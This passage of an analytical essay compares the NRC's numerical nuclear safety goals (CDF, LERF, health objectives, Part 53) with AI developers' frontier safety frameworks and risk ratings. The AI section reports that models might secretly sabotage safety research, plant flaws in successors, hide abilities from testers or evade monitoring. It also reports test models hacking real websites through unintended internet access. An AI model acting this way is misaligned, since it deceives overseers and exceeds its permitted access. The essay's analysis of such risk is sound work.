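| 4 | A core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, for all but a few existing plants; less than a one-in-ten chance that a melt leads to a large release; an objective for how well the plant is run |

The numbers in the bottom two levels do not match. A melt frequency of 10⁻⁴ and a one-in-ten chance that a melt leads to a large release give a release frequency of 10⁻⁵, ten times what level three allows, though the committee described its containment figure as a minimum.

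Nobody developed the objective for how well a plant is run. The committee wanted one because risk assessments mostly described a plant's design, and Three Mile Island had shown how much depends on the operators. In 1990 the commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but said it could not be quantified in the same way as the other objectives. They told staff to treat the quality of operation as a major source of uncertainty.

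### Seven years without a definition of "large release"

Level three came from the 1986 policy, in which the Commission proposed the one-in-a-million figure without saying how large a release had to be to count. In 1989 the staff suggested counting any release with "a potential for causing an offsite early fatality". Under that definition, the same release could count as large near a town but not in a desert. In June 1990 the Commission asked for a definition based on what escapes from the plant. It knew that the one-in-a-million figure was stricter than the health objectives, but thought the difference was less than a factor of ten.

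The staff then looked for the smallest release that could kill at least one person at a representative site. In May 1993 they reported that any definition of a large release, combined with a frequency of 10⁻⁶, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs.

To see how the gap arises, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and a release is just big enough to kill one of them. If such releases happen once in a million reactor-years, the average resident's risk is 10⁻⁶ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹ a year. The early-death objective allows 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as much. The two would match only if each large release killed half the people within a mile, which is unlikely because the wind usually carries a release in one direction and many people have time to leave.

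The advisory committee had supported the guideline but later advised dropping it. A definition consistent with the health objectives would be redundant, and a stricter one would in effect replace them. The Commission ended the work in June 1993. Regulators had chosen one in a million before working out what it would require, as the AEC had with its informal tolerance in 1973. If the staff had adopted the first workable definition, they would have made the NRC's safety goals hundreds of times stricter, even though no one had decided to tighten them.

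### How CDF and LERF stand in for deaths

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, set out a more practical measure in a 1995 guide for plant owners. The guide defined a "large early release" mainly by its timing. In such a release, radioactivity either bypasses the containment or escapes because the containment fails. A failure counts only if it lets the building's contents escape within an hour and happens no later than four hours after molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel. NRC staff adopted the idea in 1997, describing a significant release that occurs before people nearby can effectively evacuate.

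Staff set the target for large early release frequency (LERF) at 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and the target for core damage frequency (CDF) at 10⁻⁴. They chose the LERF figure by working back from the early-death objective, using existing risk studies. The risk to an average person within a mile is roughly the LERF multiplied by the chance that such a release kills that person:

10⁻⁵ × chance of death ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

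A plant at the LERF target therefore meets the objective if the chance of death, if a release occurs, is no more than 0.05, or one in 20. The NRC's 2007 feasibility study for future licensing, NUREG-1860, gives the full derivation. For the worst early releases, it uses a chance of about 0.03 from an earlier analysis of the Surry plant, so the risk is 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is below the objective.

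The study did a similar calculation for cancer, using CDF. It pessimistically assumed that every core damage accident happened with the containment wide open, and that the average person within 10 miles then had a 0.004 chance of dying of cancer caused by the accident. At a CDF of 10⁻⁴ a year, the risk is 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, a fifth of the cancer objective of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The derivation for cancer has a comfortable margin, but the one for early deaths does not. If an earthquake damaged the plant and also blocked the roads, the chance of death might double to 0.06. A plant exactly at the LERF target would then miss the early-death objective. The derivation also depends on data from light-water reactors, the water-cooled type used in every large commercial plant in the United States.

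LERF excludes late releases, however large, because people have had time to leave. That makes sense for a measure of early deaths. But a late release can still contaminate a region for decades, and CDF counts such an accident the same as one in which the containment holds.

In 2000 the staff proposed adding both targets to the safety goal policy. The Commission first agreed, but in 2001 it declined to issue the revised policy. The policy has not changed since 1986 and does not include these two targets, the numbers engineers use most, as goals.

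### Deciding what to require of existing plants

The NRC uses the targets when it considers a backfit, which is a new requirement for existing plants. If the requirement is necessary to ensure adequate protection, the NRC can impose it without showing that the benefit exceeds the cost. Otherwise, it has to show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost.

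The Commission never defined "substantial" with a number, so since 1995 staff have used the safety goals as a screening test. A change that lowers core damage frequency by 10⁻⁴ or more clearly passes. For smaller reductions, staff give a proposal more weight if a core damage accident would have more than a one-in-ten chance of breaching or bypassing the containment early. Senior officials can decide that the test does not apply.

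The test makes it harder for the NRC to require changes at plants that already meet the CDF target, so the target also protects their owners. If a plant has a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, even a change that prevented every melt would lower it by only 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the reduction that clearly counts as substantial.

After an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, NRC staff compared risks with the QHOs when considering two possible requirements, according to the NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*. One would have made plant owners move spent fuel out of cooling pools sooner, and the other would have added filters to the containment vents of some boiling water reactors. The NRC required neither. Both would have reduced land contamination, a harm the QHOs leave out.

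The staff had pointed out this gap in 1997, when they wrote that Chernobyl had shown land contamination could be a major harm to society. In 2000 they said a goal for it would send a clear message, but they still advised against a numerical goal because the models were too weak. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changing the regulations to take more account of economic damage. In 2013 the Commission chose only to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and said economic consequences were not equivalent "in regulatory character" to adequate protection.

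### Regulatory Guide 1.174 and permitted increases in risk

Owners also ask for changes, often to save money or make repairs easier. Many of these changes slightly increase the risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, explains how large an increase the NRC will normally consider.

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
| --- | --- | --- |
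| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Will consider it, unless the plant's total risk looks unusually high |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Will consider it if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Will not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, and its owner wants more time to repair an emergency diesel generator. The change would keep the generator out of service for ten more days a year. While it is out, the plant's risk runs at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The increase is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the fraction of the year:

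(1.6 × 10⁻⁴ − 4 × 10⁻⁵) × 10/365 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁶

The plant's total CDF rises to about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, still below 10⁻⁴. If one in 20 of the additional melts led to a large early release, LERF would rise by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Both increases fall in the middle row, so the NRC could approve the request. If the plant's CDF had started at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the same increase would normally have been too large to approve.

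Thirty changes of this size would add 10⁻⁴, so under the guide, owners and staff should track the cumulative effect. The owner must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins, so a low risk estimate alone does not secure approval. The guide comes close to setting a risk tolerance with a decision rule, but it is only guidance, and owners can justify a change in other ways.

The NRC now wants to use these measures more widely. Owners can already make minor changes without asking the NRC, provided that the changes do not make accidents more than minimally more likely. When the NRC wrote the current version of that rule in 1999, it did not let owners use risk assessments to show that they met this condition. A proposed NRC rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let them do so by showing that CDF and LERF change only slightly. The proposal follows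 a May 2025 order in which President Trump told the agency to overhaul its regulations.

In the same rulemaking, the NRC would define the events that a plant's safety equipment must withstand partly by how often they begin. For decades, engineers had called such events "credible" without giving a probability. The frequency thresholds would go in guidance so that applicants could argue for different ones. The NRC would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment comparing the risks and benefits to society justified it. For that assessment, staff would have to weigh total harm, which Bernthal had complained the numerical goals ignored.

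### Why the goals do not decide licences

In a memorandum of 15 June 1990, the Commission told staff to use the goals to judge the regulations in general and "not to make specific licensing decisions". The NRC would still make a separate finding of adequate protection for each plant and site, in light of all the regulations. It presumes that a plant complying with those regulations provides adequate protection, but it can demand more if it discovers a new hazard.

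The advisory committee had proposed much the same approach. Staff would assess the risk of a sample of plants. If the plants as a group met the goals, the regulations would be good enough, and if not, the NRC would have to change them. In 1989 the committee complained that staff seemed to treat the goals as merely "aspirational".

The Commission's main reason was that it considered the results of risk assessments still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The committee had listed causes of this uncertainty in 1987, including variable data, poor understanding of some physical processes, and inevitably incomplete analyses. The Commission also saw no need for a general definition of adequate protection, and noted that the plants studied so far appeared to do better than the health objectives required.

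The policy also has a practical argument in its favour. If 5 × 10⁻⁷ were a legal limit, a plant's opponents could contest every failure rate behind its risk estimate in a licensing hearing, and the owner would have a strong incentive to choose favourable rates. The Commission had already barred litigation over the goals during the 1983 trial period. But under this policy a plant can miss the goals by a wide margin and keep its licence. Checking a sample of plants can show that the regulations work on average without identifying the worst plant in the fleet.

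The Commission also declined to tighten the numbers for new reactors. EPRI and General Electric had adopted a CDF of 10⁻⁵ as a design objective, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. The Commission applauded them but said it would not base new requirements on the industry's objectives, so companies could aim for more safety without becoming legally bound to achieve it.

### The fight over a number in Part 53

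In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. The result, Part 53 of the agency's regulations, is a voluntary alternative to the older rules, which were developed around water-cooled plants. The staff's draft made the QHOs a formal safety criterion for plants licensed under one of its two pathways.

The staff argued in their *Alternative Approaches* paper that the old system worked without a numerical limit on risk because its requirements were so detailed. Those requirements specify how emergency cooling, shutdown systems and power supplies must perform, and together they justify a finding of adequate protection. The new pathway dropped much of that detail and let applicants propose their own designs and safeguards. The staff wrote that without a fixed limit on total risk, nothing would replace the combined effect of the old requirements. They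 added that the QHOs would be only one of several criteria.

The NRC staff also explained that CDF and LERF could not serve as the limit because "core damage" and "containment failure" may have no clear meaning for some new designs. In some, the fuel is molten during normal operation, and others have no traditional containment. A limit on deaths applies to any reactor, and applicants could still use simpler measures suited to their own design to show that they met it.

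Several companies and the advisory committee had raised concerns about this part of the draft, and Commissioner Annie Caputo deleted it in her vote. She objected to "inappropriately codifying specific cumulative risk numbers" in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo’s Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*. The deletion followed the 1990 memorandum and a 1995 policy in which the Commission said the goals were not for individual plants. Caputo also argued that federal law requires the NRC to consider costs unless a rule is necessary for adequate protection. A fixed risk limit would bind an applicant regardless of cost.

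Caputo was right about the policy, but the staff had a reasonable answer. When the Commission kept the goals out of licensing in 1990, it could rely on a large body of detailed rules, many of which Part 53 was meant to replace. The cost argument is harder to answer. The NRC could have avoided it by declaring the QHOs part of adequate protection, but then plants that missed them would have been unsafe by definition, and the Commission had always refused to define adequate protection with a number.

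In March 2024 the Commission told staff to remove the QHOs from the rule and instead require a more general measure of overall risk. The final rule, NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that it came more than a year before Congress's deadline.

*Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, a section of the federal regulations in the eCFR, requires an applicant to analyse the plant's risks using "comprehensive risk metrics" and show that they satisfy "risk performance objectives". A metric is what the applicant measures, such as a neighbour's yearly risk of death, and the objective is the value it must not exceed. Both must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", but the section gives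 no numbers.

NRC (2026) identified 915 comments on the proposed version of Part 53 and published replies. One commenter asked for an "actual number set" for acceptable risk. Another wanted the QHOs restored, arguing that human health should rank above efficiency. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the requirement subjective and doubted that it would keep new reactors as safe as existing ones.

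Some supporters of nuclear power were also unhappy with the missing number. One commenter pointed out that the NRC had spent years developing its own measures, and called it unrealistic to expect a company to develop one and get it approved within a single application. The commenter also warned that the NRC might hold similar applicants to different standards. *Part 53*, by the pro-nuclear research group The Breakthrough Institute, says the rule does not clearly define "safe enough", which gives applicants flexibility but also leaves them uncertain.

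Others thought even the unnumbered requirement went too far. One developer called it a "back-door" way of bringing back the QHOs and wanted the whole section deleted. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the NRC to move the measure into guidance. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), however, wanted to keep a measure of overall risk because detailed checks on separate parts of a plant may not reveal its total risk, but it did not want that measure to be the only test.

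One commenter proposed exempting any design whose postulated accidents would expose people at the site boundary to less than 1 rem. The frequency of accidents hardly matters if no accident can cause a larger dose, but the exemption would depend on the list of postulated accidents being complete, an assumption that had troubled reactor analysts since the 1950s.

The NRC replied that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". It kept the measure in the rule because moving it to guidance would remove a basic part of the framework. Applicants can comply by using the QHOs, can use CDF and LERF where they make sense, or may propose something else. The agency denied that the QHOs would become compulsory in practice.

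That denial may be too strong, because a company that chooses the QHOs knows the NRC will accept them, while one that proposes a new measure risks delay. In August 2026 the agency published a draft guide, DG-1443, to reduce this uncertainty, with comments due by 21 September. According to the NRC's notice, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the guide describes approaches that staff find acceptable. Because such guides are not binding, the NRC can still accept a weaker or stricter objective for a particular plant without changing the rule.

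### How the estimates have held up

The goals are useful only if the estimates that staff compare with them are roughly right. NUREG-1150, completed in 1990, was the NRC's main successor to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and examined five plants. For accidents that start inside the plant, it put the mean CDF at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for Surry and about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ for Peach Bottom. The earlier study had estimated 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a core melt, which is close to Surry's figure and about ten times Peach Bottom's.

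Earthquakes made the results much less certain. The study used two sets of estimates of how often strong shaking would occur, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from EPRI. Surry's mean CDF from earthquakes was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with Livermore's estimates and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with EPRI's. When internal accidents and fires were included, Surry's total missed the 10⁻⁴ target with Livermore's estimates and met it with EPRI's. The 1975 study had put the earthquake contribution at about 10⁻⁷.

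The health objectives were much easier to meet. For accidents starting inside the plant, Surry's estimated risk of early death was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, 1/25 of the objective, and all five plants met both objectives. Surry would still meet the objective if the true risk were ten times the estimate, but an error that large would change the result for a target that a plant only just meets.

The NRC's latest large study is a Level 3 PRA, which follows an accident from the first failure to the harm to the public. The agency published a draft summary for comment in May 2026, after more than a decade of work. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, Anderson (2026) wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute that the study shows "very large margins" between the operating fleet and the safety goals. Anderson also credits portable pumps and generators, which owners bought after Fukushima, with cutting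 CDF roughly in half.

The large margins are plausible, since NUREG-1150 found them too. But the project modelled only one site with two reactors in detail, and Lewis's group criticised the 1975 study for applying such limited results to the whole fleet. The trade association also has an interest in the result. Anderson uses the findings to argue that the NRC should not require full Level 3 studies of existing plants, or studies of accidents that affect several reactors at once.

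Such accidents matter because CDF treats each reactor separately. At Fukushima a single tsunami led to three meltdowns. An analyst who multiplied three separate melt probabilities would have thought this almost impossible.

The worldwide record gives a rough check on core damage estimates. Commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately gives five melted cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Several smaller accidents also damaged fuel, mostly in early or unusual reactors, and including them would raise the rate.

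With only three accidents, the true average could be from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. The table counts Fukushima as one accident and compares the record with three possible frequencies.

| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ (the NRC's CDF target) | 2 | 32% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the Reactor Safety Study) | 1 | 8% |
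| 10⁻⁵ (the industry's objective for new designs) | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is consistent with an average near the NRC's target and somewhat worse than the 1975 estimate. It makes a historical average of 10⁻⁵ very unlikely. The average doesn't show the risk of a particular reactor today, because it mixes countries, decades and designs. Chernobyl's reactor, for example, was a Soviet type that lacked full containment and that the NRC never licensed. Owners have also changed their plants after each accident.

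The record also supports the view that a melt seldom kills neighbours quickly, since none of the three accidents caused an early death from radiation among people living nearby. Fukushima nevertheless forced about 150,000 people from their homes, and Japanese officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people, to the stress and disruption that followed. Analysts who calculate LERF treat a successful evacuation as preventing deaths and do not count the deaths that an evacuation causes.

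## What AI developers' safety frameworks and AI laws state in place of an accepted risk level

The NRC published numerical safety goals, though it would not let them decide a licence. AI developers have published policies on catastrophic risk without equivalent numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, that version matched levels of model ability to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but did not attach a probability to "acceptable".

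Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It explained that the old policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies went ahead, those companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. This version separates the safeguards that the company plans whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

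Anthropic once promised to keep risk at an acceptable level, but now promises to explain its assessment of the risk instead. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on how little its own models add to it, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

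An argument about added risk, like a limit on each reactor, does not limit the total risk. If ten developers each add a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per year, each can truthfully say that it adds little to the risk from the other nine, but together they create a chance of about 4.9% per year. Bernthal's proposed limit for the whole reactor fleet was meant to cover this kind of total. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

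Some of the policy's commitments also depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is "contained". If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying development if that is necessary to do so. The policy makes no commitment for the more likely case where some competitors are careful and others are not, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

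Anthropic does not give a general number for the size of the harm either. In a footnote, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Its most concrete threshold applies only to new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which count if they could do as much damage as COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, so an attack that killed 100,000 people would fall far below that threshold.

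### Five frameworks side by side

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The table compares the latest version with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Company and version | Severity of harm in numbers | Accepted probability of that harm | What triggers stronger safeguards or a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
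| Anthropic, July 2026 | None in general; comparable to COVID-19 for new weapons | None | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | None | "Critical capability levels" |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | None | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe |
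| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None | Scores on tests of the model's answers |

OpenAI and xAI thus specify the severity of harm but not the probability they would accept. Their severity figures differ by a factor of at least ten for deaths and at least 100 for financial damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be severe enough to count under only one of the two frameworks.

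Like Anthropic, other companies take their rivals into account. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that some safeguards would lose much of their value unless other developers adopted them too. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has a similar effect, because a model does not reach the threshold if it offers attackers only what they can already get elsewhere.

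OpenAI's framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it, though OpenAI was still classifying models under the framework in September 2026. Its new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards, and a model that crosses its highest threshold can still go on sale. A capability threshold like this triggers further precautions, whereas the NRC's 10⁻⁴ figure describes how often core damage may happen.

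### What one threshold implies

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Once a model reaches this threshold, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

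To turn this into a level of risk, an analyst would need at least four more numbers: how many people try, how often they would succeed without the model, how often they would succeed with its full help, and how many of them the safeguards stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people with the necessary training make a serious attempt each year. Each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without the model and a one in 1,000 chance with its full help. Anyone the safeguards stop still has only the one in 100,000 chance.

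| Situation | Expected successful attacks per year |
| --- | --- |
| No model | 0.001 |
| Model with no safeguards | 0.1 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of attackers | 0.011 |
| Safeguards stop 99% of attackers | 0.002 |

The model has crossed the same threshold in the last three rows, but the risk varies by a factor of 50. If only ten people tried each year, every figure in the table would be ten times lower. The threshold describes only how much the model helps, not the other factors that affect the risk.

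The recommended standard is still ambiguous. Even with the best safeguards in the table, attacks are twice as likely as they would be without the model. A critic could call that significantly more likely, and the developer could reply that the increase is only one in 1,000 per year. If an average attack would kill a million people, the increase would mean an average of 1,000 more deaths a year. The word "significantly" leaves unclear whether Anthropic would accept that. The NRC had the same problem with its 1986 goal of "no significant additional risk", so it added the health objectives to let staff test whether the goal was met.

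Safeguards have affected risk in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic afterwards raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap did not change the models' abilities, so checking them against the capability threshold could not have revealed the extra risk.

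### Why xAI's one in 20 is a test score

xAI is the exception to the lack of probabilities, at least in appearance. In August 2025 it published what it called "risk acceptance criteria". To deploy a model, the company wanted it to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", which are questions about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons that the model is supposed to refuse. A second criterion, meant to address loss of control, required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a published test called MASK.

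These numbers are written as limits, and anyone who can run the tests can check them. But one in 20 is the fraction of listed questions that a model answers, not the accepted chance of harm. Estimating the chance of harm from that fraction requires knowing how many people ask such questions, how useful the answers are, and what else an attacker would need.

An attacker can also ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse the same question every time, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. The test could also overstate the risk, since an answer counted against the model might be vague or wrong.

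In a reactor study, a number like xAI's score would appear at the bottom of a fault tree, many steps away from any estimate of deaths. The score could be a useful input to a similar calculation, but xAI used it as the final criterion.

### Why developers chose capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says frameworks face the difficulty of "preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". Developers can test what a model is able to do before they release it, but they have no data on how often a model of that ability causes a disaster, because no such disaster has happened. The AEC similarly had almost no accident statistics in the 1950s. The risk also depends on the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences, which are largely outside a developer's control.

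Anthropic's changes to its safety policy suggest that even capabilities are hard to measure in advance. Its first policy required a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would catch a dangerous ability well before a model acquired it. The company removed the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to predict the right size with confidence. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) kept a remark from that time that quantitative predictions might "become necessary" in future. In the 2026 rewrite, it also stopped listing the specific safeguards that future models would need, which it had come to see as too rigid, and asked for strong arguments instead. Anthropic acknowledges that, with this flexibility, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

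OpenAI has gone in a similar direction with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wants developers to prepare such documentation before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. But it doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not foresee.

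A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough for a given use, so it needs a standard for acceptable risk. British nuclear regulators provide one in two published figures. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. Following them can show that a company has worked carefully, but a reviewer still has to decide how much remaining risk to allow.

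Anthropic's chief executive states the aim in words, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero but that the right choices can make them "very small" (Amodei, 2026). Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build it. This is also true of reactors, as Rasmussen's calculation about testing the valves at Surry showed. The probability of disaster can still be estimated when it depends on people's choices, and the estimate can show which choices matter.

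### A scored comparison

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the frameworks. The team, from SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes risk management for AI, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. These covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. For each company on each criterion, the team published a score, supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

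Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
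| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The criterion on risk tolerance is in the last row, where even the best available practices scored worst. SaferAI's team wanted companies to state both a probability and a severity, and every company scored below 25%. The team found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions, quantitative or qualitative. Companies could therefore have scored higher without using numbers, by describing in words what would count as an acceptable outcome.

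Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for wanting an explicit risk tolerance. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders have difficulty examining it. A written tolerance also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards. The team thought some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and warned that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could all lower their standards together. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, after the study. It explained the change, but because it had never said how much risk was acceptable, nobody can calculate how far the standard moved.

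The scores have limits, some of which the team acknowledges. The team assessed what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. It checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The standard came from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study. A low score partly reflects how far a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. This matters less for the finding on risk tolerance, which readers can check by looking for a probability in the documents.

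The NRC did not publish its goals until reactors had been producing commercial power in the United States for almost 30 years, and after one serious accident there and another abroad. Stelling and colleagues accept that AI developers' low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they argue that AI developers have less room to learn from accidents than other industries did, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible, and because a model might hide dangerous abilities from its testers.

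### "Low", "very low" and "somewhat likely"

When Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk" across all its deployed models, but it has given its headline ratings in words. Earlier that month, in a separate assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the risk of sabotage by the model as "very low but not negligible". In another assessment, its rating was "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. Readers can tell from these phrases that Anthropic became somewhat more worried, but not whether the risk had risen by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

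Anthropic published its next full Risk Report in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers or a reasonable person would reject. Such a model could, for example, secretly corrupt safety research or plant flaws in its successors.

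The structure of Anthropic's argument resembles a reactor risk analysis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main steps in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic first divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment present almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It then treats each part as the probability that the problem exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the fraction of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

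Anthropic then describes the factors in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) states that severe and widespread unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, the catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The result depends heavily on how a reader interprets these terms. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for a probability of 5% to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything up to 10%.

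If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work, they have a 40% chance of failing. If "very unlikely" is read on the intelligence agencies' scale, the chance that the problem exists and the safeguards fail would be between 2% and 8%. If "very unlikely" meant one in 1,000, that chance would be 0.04%. Few people would call a risk of catastrophe of several per cent very low, so Anthropic presumably had smaller probabilities in mind or expected less harm in most cases, and its wording is consistent with either.

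Mowshowitz also objects that the two factors may not be independent. Widespread misalignment that nobody knows about must already have escaped the company's tests and monitoring. If the same blind spot would also stop the safeguards from working, their chance of failing would be close to 100%, rather than the 40% in this example. GE's estimate for failed scrams had the same flaw, but the effect here is much smaller, a factor of two and a half, because Anthropic did not assume that its safeguards were very reliable. Anthropic also acknowledges that many of the report's later claims would fail if its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, were wrong.

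Mowshowitz points to recent evidence that Anthropic can miss problems. During its tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until it did a large review after similar trouble at OpenAI. This is a good reason to doubt a high estimate of how well its monitoring works, though it does not show that Anthropic would miss deliberate sabotage.

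Anthropic reasoned that the claims supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. This sensible adjustment resembles the NRC's use of the mean, except that an NRC analyst can show how much the uncertainty raised the figure, while Anthropic's readers learn only that it was enough to change the rating.

### METR's reviews and a factor of two

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the February 2026 claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly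 have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

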